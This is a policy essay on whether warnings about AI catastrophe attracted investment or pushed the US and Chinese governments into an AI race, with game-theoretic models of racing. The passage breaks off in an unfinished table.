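In July 2026 Anthropic ran a television advertisement that raised the dangers of AI, called "There's hope in hard questions". *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson* (Gioino, 2026) describes how it opened on a burning house, then showed facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person asleep on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Sam Altman wrote that he had thought it was satire.

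Gioino thinks such messages drive customers away, as airlines learned. By the 1930s, according to the historian Richard Popp, airlines had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in their advertisements, because they might make people think of a crash. But in the 1980s, Pan Am advertised its security during a wave of threats against transatlantic flights. In 1988, a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, killing 270 people. One aviation security expert says the bombing persuaded the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

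The airlines' experience is more relevant to dangers that mainly affect the customer, such as an AI agent that deletes a company's files, than to extinction. Travelers can avoid a plane crash by staying home, but canceling a Claude subscription would not protect anyone from extinction. Someone who fears extinction therefore has little selfish reason to stop using AI at work.

Gioino cites polls showing that Americans have become more suspicious of AI. In one, more than three-quarters said they trust it only rarely or sometimes, even though its use keeps growing. Distrust and use can evidently rise together, so the polls don't show that warnings drove away many customers. Amodei denies that the warnings caused the distrust at all, and blames the industry for not yet delivering enough of the benefits it promised.

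She also thinks the warnings did win over engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who saw Anthropic's concern as diligence. If so, a bank that already plans to buy a chatbot might choose the supplier that worries most about accidents. Warnings could plausibly make money this way even from customers who never think about how powerful AI might become.

### Experiments on warnings and appeal

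In 1996 the psychologists Brad Bushman and Angela Stack published experiments on warning labels for violent television. They gave people descriptions of programs, with or without a warning, and asked how much they wanted to watch each one. The warnings made people more interested in the violent programs. A common explanation is that people dislike being told what to avoid and so want it more.

The television result applies to AI only in part. Choosing a program takes almost no money or effort, and some viewers want violence and can use the label to find it. A company that needs help with its invoices isn't looking for danger. Most warnings about AI also don't forbid customers anything, although GPT-2 and Mythos Preview came close because the public couldn't have them. The television result makes it more believable that warnings get people curious enough to read about a model or try a chatbot.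 It is weak evidence that warnings lead to corporate contracts or billion-dollar investments, which usually involve months of checking.

Several recent experiments have tested warnings about AI directly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether humanlike descriptions of AI change people's views, and found little or no effect. They also gave one group articles about catastrophic risks, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. They recruited people in the United States online and asked for their views before and after the reading. After they excluded those who failed a reading test, 815 people remained, 97 of them in the catastrophe group. One passage given to that group said that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons", so those readers were told about AI's power and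 its danger together.

The catastrophe articles substantially changed readers' perceptions of AI. Most of the questions were about losing control of AI, responsibility for harm, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues also asked whether AI would be as good as human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, and whether people would prefer it to a human. Those questions are the most relevant to the advertising argument. A general change in perceptions doesn't show that the warning made AI more attractive, because someone could finish the articles far more afraid of losing control of AI and no keener on an AI doctor.

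Live events can also change people's minds. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), audience members at a Harvard talk estimated the existential risk from advanced AI if its development went unimpeded. Their median estimate rose from 50% before the talk to 70% after it, and the people who knew least about the subject changed their estimates most. The audience was not typical, since its members had chosen to attend a talk on AI risk. An earlier experiment by Hoes and Gilardi, described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about AI's present harms.

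Experiments closer to actual buying mostly point against the advertising argument. The American Marketing Association's *Think Twice Before Marketing AI as "Better than Humans"* summarizes four studies in which presenting AI products as superior to people made consumers see AI as a threat to humanity, rate the brand lower and become more inclined to boycott it. The effect was strongest in people who were already anxious about AI, and less anxious people reacted neutrally. The advertising argument assumes that warnings of danger make people believe in AI's power and want the product, but in these studies claims about AI's power made people think of the danger and like the product less.

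Warnings about mistakes seem to discourage people too. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested messages about the risks of using language models for health questions and found the messages reduced trust without making people more confident about when to rely on the models. One participant said that unreliability "seems to make it useless" unless people use it in a structured way. We should expect this, because a warning that a model makes things up doesn't imply that it is powerful.

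None of these experiments measured whether a catastrophe warning made people buy an AI product or invest in an AI company. They also tested the general public, and venture capitalists might react differently. The evidence so far shows that talk of catastrophe makes ordinary people more worried, but not that the worry makes them want AI more.

### Money that arrives after a warning

The New Republic pointed out that Anthropic raised $30 billion 17 days after Amodei's essay, and said that this was "not coincidental". The timing is much weaker evidence than it looks, because investors rarely negotiate a deal of that size in 17 days, so the talks probably began before the essay appeared. The magazine also noted that, on the day Axios reported a later warning from Anthropic, the Financial Times reported that the company wanted to raise tens of billions more. But Anthropic would not have decided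 to raise that much because of a news story published the same day.

Anthropic also warns people so often that some funding announcements are bound to follow a warning closely by chance. If a company issued one major warning every 30 days, a funding announcement on a random date would have a better than even chance of coming within 17 days of the last warning. To show that the timing matters, a critic would need to show that money arrives faster after warnings than at other times. The table of 2026 events provides little evidence of this, since the $65 billion round closed before Anthropic published its June call for a slowdown.

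A better model can also cause both the warning and the revenue. Mythos could find security flaws, so Anthropic had a reason to worry about hackers and software companies had a reason to want access. Sales would then rise after the warning even if nobody had heard it. The Los Angeles Times attributes Anthropic's recent growth to the late 2025 release of its programming tool, Claude Code, and people can judge a programming tool by using it.

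*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) distinguishes whether investment in AI has increased from whether talk of existential risk caused the increase, two questions that critics often merge. It finds the same confusion in complaints that such talk lets technology executives dominate policy debates. Those executives were already rich and powerful, which is probably why politicians listen to them.

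The right study would compare companies that warned of danger with similar companies that had similar models but gave no warnings. There are too few frontier developers for this to work well, and most of their leaders have warned about AI at some point. Customers would be easier to study. A company could send half of its prospective buyers a message about catastrophic risk and compare how many in each group signed up. Companies may have run tests like this privately, since the results would be useful to them.

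Even if a warning raises money, it may not speed up AI. By the end of June 2026 Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to the prospectus figures that Zvi quotes, so most of that money hadn't yet paid for research or computing. The cash still helped, because suppliers more readily sign long contracts with a company that has so much in the bank, and Anthropic had agreed to spend around $450 billion on cloud computing over the next seven to ten years. But the effect on AI's progress may come years after the investment.

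Warnings that only move customers from one developer to another add even less. If a bank picks Anthropic over OpenAI because Anthropic sounds more careful, Anthropic gains about as much revenue as OpenAI loses. The race might get tighter, but the industry as a whole has no more money to spend.

Warnings about cyberattacks are more likely to bring in new money than warnings about extinction. Axios explained that if AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy more of it to defend themselves. A hospital with no plans to buy AI might change its mind after reading that criminals can use AI to find flaws in the hospital's software. The hospital can't defend itself against extinction in the same way, so a warning about extinction gives it much less reason to buy AI.

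## Did talk of AI's power and danger set governments racing?

A hospital that fears hackers with AI can buy AI to defend itself, and a government can reason the same way about a rival state. If people the government trusts say that AI will decide which country is the most powerful, and it can't be sure its rival will hold back, it has a reason to build AI even if those people were warning against it.

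*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts experts' views into doctrines, two of which help explain this. Under the dominance doctrine, the first country to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) can easily disarm everyone else. Under the extinction doctrine, people lose control of superintelligence, which then kills or permanently disempowers them. Believers in the two doctrines largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its owners can control it. So an official who accepts all of an extinction warning except the loss of control ends up believing the dominance doctrine.

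Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing on this basis is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about surviving, then a race makes war between great powers, loss of control over the AI and damage to liberal democracy more likely. But a government could accept all that, and even fully believe a warning of extinction, and still race because it expects its rival to carry on. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

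### Race talk before ChatGPT

Governments were describing AI as a contest long before the letters of 2023. In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. That same year Vladimir Putin said that the leading nation in AI would "become the ruler of the world", but he did not suggest that the machines might get out of control. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) reports that by April 2019 more than a dozen governments had announced national AI initiatives, and that the White House and the Pentagon had plans of their own.

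Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh were already worried about this way of talking in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). They considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including cut corners on safety and a greater chance of conflict. But they thought the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were competing for a small pool of researchers and China had announced ambitious goals.

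Ó hÉigeartaigh later made a stronger claim in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), arguing that the race between the United States and China to build AGI began as a fiction told mainly in the West. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026), he wrote that the story of China racing to superintelligence and using it to gain lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He accepts that a lead in AI could at some point become permanent, but he fears that if enough people in Washington believe China is racing, they will act in ways that make China race. Contributors to a 2026 collection of Cambridge essays had the same fear, according to Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging*.

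American tech executives were citing competition with China to win support in Washington years before ChatGPT. In 2017, according to The New Yorker, Sam Altman sought billions of dollars of public money for OpenAI by telling American intelligence officials that China already had an "AGI Manhattan Project" under way. One of the officials later concluded that the Chinese project "was just being used as a sales pitch". Altman had himself proposed a Manhattan Project for AI in his 2015 email to Elon Musk. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

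### Chip controls and the people behind them

In October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out, the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department justified the rules by citing China's military modernization and human rights abuses. ChatGPT and the letters of 2023 came too late to explain the decision, but older warnings might have played a part.

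WIRED traced the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank, and in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had researched existential risk at Oxford and worked at the National Security Commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that China's progress "should concern all Americans". The commission wanted a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Using chips against China also fitted CSET's view of the technology. The center's paper *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong* lists computing power as one of the three ingredients of AI competition and says policymakers were giving most of their attention to the other two, data and algorithms.

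Transformer reports that the controls came partly from a belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The Wire China reports much the same, but Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote that article and the research behind Transformer's, so they aren't independent sources. Transformer discloses that its main funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also funded CSET. That gave it a reason to be gentle with these officials, but it was not.

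Matheny's earlier job shows that he knew the case for fearing AI, but not that this was why he wanted the controls. Many people who never thought about extinction wanted them too. The controls were also meant to slow China's AI, which makes them an unlikely way to speed up AI overall. But they may not have slowed China, since Phenomenal World (2025) judges them at least as likely to have spurred Chinese innovation as to have contained it.

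After ChatGPT's release, senior Biden officials adopted the more specific ideas that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever got there first a lasting "decisive strategic advantage". These ideas came largely from people who feared AI. Nick Bostrom, for example, had discussed in *Superintelligence* how the first project to succeed might take over the world. The officials' adoption of these ideas is probably the best evidence that alarm about AI reached a government and made it more competitive. In January 2025, Axios reporters wrote that every background conversation they had with Biden's senior people came back to China.

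The public warnings of 2023 first turned governments' attention to safety. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) noted that Britain's prime minister, Rishi Sunak, spoke of the threat of "superintelligent" AI after meeting the heads of AI companies, and that Biden described an Oval Office discussion of whether AI could "overtake human thinking and planning". The subject also came up in Congress and at the UN Security Council. The policy that Carnegie linked to this talk was a British summit on AI safety, which suggests that Britain had not decided to race.

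Some people warned of AI's dangers while arguing against slowing its development. In July 2023, two months after signing the extinction statement, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that AI posed "extraordinarily grave threats to U.S. national security" within two to three years. He also argued that pausing American development would hand AI's power to "adversaries who do not share our values". Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that describing the danger this way encourages acceleration rather than regulation. Amodei may have believed both the warning and the argument against a pause. But a senator who already distrusted China would have found the argument against a pause much easier to act on, because it only required American companies to continue what they were doing.

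### "Situational Awareness" and a Manhattan Project

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that militaries without superintelligence would soon be hopelessly outclassed. He wrote that the race would put "the free world's very survival" at stake. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes that line as typical of the case for racing. Aschenbrenner wanted a trillion-dollar program of computing and power plants.

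Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control seriously and used it as an argument for speed. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since a country that is well ahead can use part of its lead to make AI safe. He argued that once America was clearly winning, it could offer China a share of the benefits in return for safety rules and a promise not to build its own.

For this to work, Rendall and colleagues point out, the United States would have to reach superintelligence without provoking an attack from China, and then either persuade China to accept its terms or disarm it with bearable losses. The American government would also have to care about safety once it was ahead. Although a monopoly on superintelligence could stop a dictator abroad, it could just as easily help one in the United States.

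Shortly after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund with the same name, which reportedly came to manage more than $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centers. So talk of AI's power, mixed with a good deal about its danger, probably attracted some investors, but buying shares in a chip company from another shareholder doesn't by itself build anything.

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which only advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This came five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, but the timing doesn't prove that the commission got the idea from him, since people had been comparing AI to the Manhattan Project for years. In May 2023, for example, Samuel Hammond had called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety".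 The commission's sentence didn't mention safety. In it, the commission treated AGI as something to acquire, like a bomb, without suggesting that the owner might be unable to control it.

### Stargate, DeepSeek and "global dominance"

Donald Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, the same day. David Sacks, then the White House's top AI adviser, said that R1 showed how competitive the race was and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. Given the timing, Trump is very unlikely to have been reacting to R1, but its release gave his officials a better argument for a decision he had already made.

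The next day Alexandr Wang, head of the data company Scale AI, ran a full-page ad in the Washington Post telling Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". That week Trump also endorsed Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and other companies to put $500 billion into data centers. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) describes Stargate as AGI hype turned into industrial infrastructure and justified by the need to stay competitive. Trump's support may well help the companies get land and electricity. But they had been building data centers before he took office, so a race between governments does not explain the whole $500 billion.

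On 23 January Trump ordered his staff to write a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July. Its first line says the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The administration promised to remove regulatory barriers, speed up permits for data centers, discourage states from regulating AI and buy more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon.

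Some of the officials behind this policy didn't believe AGI was imminent. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called the idea "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". For Sacks, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". This is ordinary commercial rivalry between countries, and it leads to different decisions than a race to AGI would. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes the logic of an AGI race as maximum acceleration at home and maximum denial of chips to Beijing. The Trump administration has kept the acceleration but let Nvidia ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government that shared Aschenbrenner's beliefs would not allow those sales, because the chips could help China reach AGI first.

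In 2026 the language of winning continued. Treasury secretary Scott Bessent even put it in terms of safety, writing that the real threat to AI safety was "letting any nation other than the United States set the global standard". In September, as the heads of AI companies were calling for a slower pace, Trump declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It is tempting to count this as a perverse effect, since he answered a warning with a promise to race. But he had been promising the same thing since January 2025, so the warning failed to slow him down rather than setting him off. (His government did agree to a dialogue on AI with China later that month.)

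The table lists the main American decisions and statements, with the reasons their authors gave.

| Date | Decision or statement | Stated reason | Danger of losing control of AI given as a reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Chip export controls | China's military and human rights abuses | No |
| June 2024 | "Situational Awareness" (private essay) | The free world's survival | Yes, as a reason to build a lead |
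| November 2024 | Call for a "Manhattan Project-like program" | Acquiring AGI first | No |
| January 2025 | Trump's order on AI | "Global AI dominance" | No |
| January 2025 | Stargate (private, with Trump's support) | Staying competitive | No |
| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | "Global dominance" | No |
| September 2026 | Trump's statement | Whoever wins AI wins | No |

Only the private essay gives the danger of AI as a reason to go faster. Officials may have had fears they didn't publish, as the reporting on Biden's staff suggests. But governments usually publicize a threat when they want money or powers to meet it, and the threat they publicized here was China.

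### National security as an argument against rules

Abiri argues that since 2022 officials and companies in many countries have adopted what he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race, or "win first, tidy up later". He cites Senator Ted Cruz, who said when announcing a hearing in 2025 that America would beat China by out-innovating it, not by saddling developers with "European-style regulations". He also cites a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI that the House of Representatives passed in May 2025. Supporters defended the ban as necessary to avoid losing to China, but it never became law.

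The companies made the same argument when the government asked for advice on its Action Plan. OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and complained about state laws. According to Transformer, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal, including one to loosen the copyright rules on training data. Google asked Congress to override state laws on frontier models, partly for national security. Anthropic wanted the government to remove barriers to building power supplies, saying American developers might otherwise have to move abroad.

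It is hard to tell how much of this is sincere. A company that wants cheap electricity and no copyright lawsuits would benefit from bringing up China whether or not it is worried. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls talk of an arms race a "critical asset" for American AI companies because it wins them government patronage. But OpenAI and Anthropic have also asked for some measures that a purely cynical company might not want, such as federal agencies able to assess powerful models quickly.

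Many people who use this argument dismiss extinction warnings. In an essay against AI safety regulation, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI" was China winning global dominance. His firm paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before release, and told Californians that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". An advocacy group with money from Meta, whose leaders hadn't signed the extinction statement, ran similar advertisements in 2025. These opponents of regulation talked about a race in reply to people who gave warnings, so in a sense the warnings provoked that talk. But Zuckerberg had used the same reply in 2018 about privacy and facial recognition, and a technology company facing any serious regulation would probably have used it again.

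Abiri also doubts that a country would gain much by giving up its safety rules. He cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese models shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. If a lead disappears in about a year, it isn't worth giving up safety rules to get one, even for a country that cares only about speed.

### Is China racing to AGI?

Chinese leaders also speak of AI as a competition. In October 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that China should occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in the People's Daily in February 2025 that AI was a "strategic commanding height for competition among major powers". In April 2025 Xi called AI a "strategic technology" and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software.

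Abiri takes such statements as signs of a Chinese Regulation Sacrifice. But Xi's April speech can be read differently. He also warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges", and the official report's headline called for AI development that was self-reliant, "strongly oriented toward applications" and orderly. A country trying to reach superintelligence before its rival would not normally emphasize orderly development in a headline.

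After ChatGPT came out, Beijing wrote rules for systems like it. The final version, from July 2023, dropped some of the draft's harshest demands, including blanket licensing and an unrealistic requirement that chatbots be accurate. Reuters called it "far less onerous" and thought Beijing wanted to support the industry. But companies still had to register their algorithms, pass security assessments and respect "core socialist values". It looks as though Beijing had seen a foreign product and wanted Chinese companies to compete with it, while keeping control of what they published. Abiri concedes that the evidence for any motive is circumstantial, because Beijing doesn't debate such decisions in public.

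That month China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony and obstructing other countries' development. He presumably meant the United States and its chip controls, then nine months old. The self-fulfilling race has partly happened, in that American officials who feared Chinese AI cut off its supply of chips, and Xi now treats making chips at home as a priority.

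According to The Wire China, ChatGPT didn't persuade most of China's influential policy advisers that AGI was imminent. They saw such models as a promising step toward AGI, but probably not enough to reach it. When Chinese companies came close to matching the best Western models in 2024, the government responded by pushing harder for adoption through a program called AI+. As Transformer points out, AI+ doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence. Its purpose is to get AI into ordinary industries to help the economy and an aging population. The Five-Year Plan that China released in March 2026 mentions AGI only to say that the country will "explore development paths" toward it.

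Some Chinese scientists have wanted more. In 2023 Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, urged the government to give AGI the kind of priority it once gave to nuclear weapons and satellites. This is about as close as a Chinese scientist has come to Aschenbrenner's essay, but Zhu doubts that making language models larger will lead to AGI. He thinks a truly general AI needs a body to act in the physical world. If Beijing followed his advice in full, it might spend heavily on robots and relatively little on a Chinese equivalent of Stargate.

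Funding for Chinese AI so far doesn't suggest a race either. Zhipu, one of the Chinese companies that do talk about AGI, raised about $2 billion in its funding rounds and share offering, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The Chinese government also hasn't concentrated the country's computing power, which it would have to do for a serious state program of the kind Silicon Valley imagines. China's top planning body compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, and a six-month lead in getting technologies like these doesn't decide which country wins.

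This evidence has limits. A secret program would not appear in a Five-Year Plan, and Rendall and colleagues say only that China isn't racing "at any rate in public". Alibaba's chief executive has said that AGI is his company's main goal. Much of the case that Beijing isn't racing also comes from Ó hÉigeartaigh and his co-authors, although other specialists, such as Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, read Chinese policy similarly. China's models have stayed close to America's anyway. If its companies can keep up while the government concentrates on factories, the government's intentions may not reassure American officials.

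Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, thinks there are already two barely controlled races, one between companies and one between superpowers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't think there is a race to AGI yet. They disagree partly over what "race" means. China and the United States compete over chips, exports and military uses of AI, and fear of the other side affects how fast each moves. There is much less evidence that fear of American AGI determines how fast China works on AGI.

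### What moved the governments

The last two American administrations suggest that extinction warnings did not make governments race. Biden's staff worried about AGI, and they wrote a safety order, which Trump later revoked, as well as the chip controls. Trump's advisers mostly dismissed AGI and were far keener on speed. If the warnings had driven the race, the officials who took them most seriously should have raced hardest. The comparison is rough because the two administrations differ in many other ways.

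Claims that AI would bring strategic advantage did move governments, and officials repeatedly gave them as their reason for acting. But the claims were more persuasive at some times than at others. In 2017, Altman's claim that China had a Manhattan Project for AI left at least one intelligence official unimpressed. Seven years later, a congressional commission called for an American one. GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 had come out in between, and they probably did more than anything else to make officials believe that AI mattered for national power, though lobbying had also grown a great deal by then.

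The warnings contributed less directly to the race. People who were afraid of AI developed much of the theory that the first country to build superintelligence could rule the world, and some of them brought it into government. Without them, the US government would probably still have competed with China over AI, as it does over ships and batteries, but it might not have thought of the competition as having a definite end.

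Even where governments did race, they may not have sped up AI development much. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, but the 2024 request was less than 1% of the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft that year. Faster permits and fewer rules could matter more than direct spending, especially now that data centers have trouble getting electricity, but nobody has measured how many months these changes save.

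The greater danger may be that one government's race talk pushes the other to race. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the meeting that the plan's first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. Rendall and colleagues think Washington could goad Beijing into a real race this way, and that the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, or both countries might lose control of the AI. War is a risk partly because nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so each side could misjudge the other's strength, and a state that feared a sudden leap by its rival might attack first.

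They also see a reason why war over AI is unlikely for now. Politicians with no experience of superintelligence tend to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them careless about losing control of AI but also less likely to bomb a data center to stop somebody else from building it. Warnings that overcome this disbelief may make a government more careful with its own AI and much more frightened of AI built by others.

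## When does a warning make competitors speed up?

The same warning can lead one company to build AI and another to stay out, partly because companies differ in how much they think their own decision changes the danger.

### An entry decision

Take a company that is considering whether to start building frontier AI. (The example and its numbers are made up and come from no study.) The company has a chance $p$ of winning the race, values the prize at $V$ and must spend $C$ to compete. A catastrophe would cost it $L$. It also has some belief about $\Delta d$, which is how much its own entry would raise the probability of a catastrophe. If it goes by expected gains and losses, it enters when

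$$pV - C > \Delta d \, L$$

Suppose the company has a 10% chance of winning, the prize is worth 40 and competing costs 5. The company thinks its entry wouldn't affect the danger, so $\Delta d$ is zero. It expects to lose 1 by entering, so it stays out. Then it hears a warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to transform the world. It decides the prize is worth 100, expects to gain 5, and enters.

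Now suppose the company thinks its entry would add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in which it would lose 1,000. The expected loss of 10 exceeds the gain of 5, so the company stays out even after hearing how large the prize is. If its entry added only half a percentage point, the expected loss would equal the gain. Nobody can measure such a small effect, so a founder who wants to build AI can easily settle on an estimate low enough to justify entering.

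A warning often makes both the prize and the catastrophe seem bigger. Raising the prize from 40 to 100 adds 6 to the company's expected gain. If the company thinks its entry raises the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, the warning has to raise its estimate of the loss by 600 to cancel this out. If it thinks its entry adds only a hundredth of a percentage point, the required increase is 60,000. Making a warning more frightening therefore does little to deter people who think their own entry hardly changes the danger.

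People who believe AI is inevitable, as Altman did in his 2015 email to Musk, are in this position because they expect somebody else to cause the catastrophe if they don't.

Founders who think they are more careful than their rivals see the danger as a reason to enter, because for them $\Delta d$ is negative. If the company thinks its entry would lower the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point, it counts 10 in favor of entering and joins even when the prize is worth only 40. A warning that doubles its estimate of the loss raises that 10 to 20, so the warning can attract such a founder without making AI sound more profitable.

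A larger prize can attract only so many companies. If enough rivals enter to reduce the company's chance of winning from 10% to 4%, it expects to lose 1 again, even with a prize of 100. The calculation also leaves out time, so it can't show whether an extra company would make AI arrive sooner. And $L$ includes only the company's own loss. A founder who cares about other people would count their losses too, and would stay out at a much smaller $\Delta d$.

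### When a worse catastrophe doesn't slow anyone down

Companies that are already racing face a slightly different decision. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two competitors who must each decide when to deploy AGI. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the AGI is safe, and the leader gets most of its value $V$ while the follower gets a share $S$. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs both of them $D$. Their expected payoffs are

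$$\text{Leader} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{Follower} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a competitor compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever $V$ exceeds $I/((1-2S)\pi)$, however large $D$ is.

For example, suppose the cost is 5, the chance of safety is 50% and the follower's share is zero. Each competitor then wants to deploy first once AGI is worth more than 10. But if a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, the leader can expect to gain only if AGI is worth more than 110, and a loss of 1,000 raises that threshold to 1,010. Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region", because when AGI's value falls within it, competitors deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger but doesn't change the value at which competitors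 deploy.

Tan says this is consistent with 2024 and 2025, when the race between the United States and China accelerated while experts were issuing warnings. But in this version of the model, a warning that only raises $D$ neither slows the race nor speeds it up, so something else would have to explain the acceleration.

A warning could speed up the race by lowering what competitors expect the follower to get. In this model, if they think the follower would still get 40% of the value, they wait until AGI is worth 50 before deploying, compared with 10 if they think the follower would get nothing. People who warn that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world are in effect saying that the follower would get nothing. In the model, that claim makes competitors hurry, and warning them about everyone dying doesn't slow them down.

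Tan also considers competitors who think their own AGI would be safer than their rival's. Each then gains an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium":

$$D(\pi_{\text{self}} - \pi_{\text{rival}})$$

If a catastrophe would mean a loss of 1,000 and a competitor thinks its own AGI is one percentage point more likely to be safe than its rival's, the premium is 10. That is more than the cost of 5, so the competitor would deploy first even if AGI had no commercial value. In this case, a worse catastrophe brings deployment forward. Two competitors can both reason this way, although at least one must be wrong about who is safer.

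All this depends on each competitor expecting the other to deploy anyway. If neither deployed, neither would risk the catastrophe, and its size would matter a great deal. Tan contrasts his model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, who study the choice competitors face before a race begins. They find both sides can have good reason to hold back if the expected harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. So a warning may be more likely to prevent a race than to slow one already under way.

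Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) reach a more hopeful result about warnings in *AI Safety and Competition*. They model two companies that can launch an AI product now or test it first and launch later. An unsafe product can cause a catastrophe, but the company is liable for part of the harm and can withdraw the product. When the chance of danger is low, the companies may launch too early because each wants the larger market share that comes from being first. When it is higher, too few launch early because each would rather let the other find out whether the technology is safe. When it is higher still, neither launches early. A believable warning should therefore delay launches.

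The difference comes mostly from who bears the harm. In Choi and colleagues' model, a company can avoid liability by waiting, whereas in Tan's it suffers as much from a rival's catastrophe as from its own. This suggests that warnings about accidents a company could be sued for may restrain competitors better than warnings about extinction, which would kill people at cautious companies too.

Even in Choi and colleagues' model, under some conditions both companies might wait or both might rush, depending on what each expects the other to do. The researchers call the rush a race driven by fear of missing out. A warning that convinced each company its rival was about to launch could plausibly start such a race. But the model covers only the launch of a finished technology, so we can't use it to predict whether anyone would do the research faster.

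### "Racing to the Precipice"

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition might lead AI developers to neglect safety. In the model, $n$ teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and $\mu$ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, for example, there is a 70% chance that its AI works and a 30% chance of disaster.

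A team gets 1 if it builds a working AI and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team builds a working AI, it gets $1-e$, where $e$ measures enmity. At $e=0$ the team doesn't mind who wins, and at $e=1$ it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own level of safety.

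The calculation is easiest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety $s$ by a small amount $\varepsilon$ raises its chance of winning by about $\varepsilon/\mu$. Beating a rival is worth $se$, so the cut gains it $\varepsilon se/\mu$. But the team would have won $1/n$ of the time anyway, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely, for an expected loss of $\varepsilon/n$. The gain equals the loss at $s=\mu/(en)$, and teams choose full safety if that figure is above 1.

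Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table shows the results of their formulas for an example with maximum enmity ($e=1$) and $\mu=2$.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
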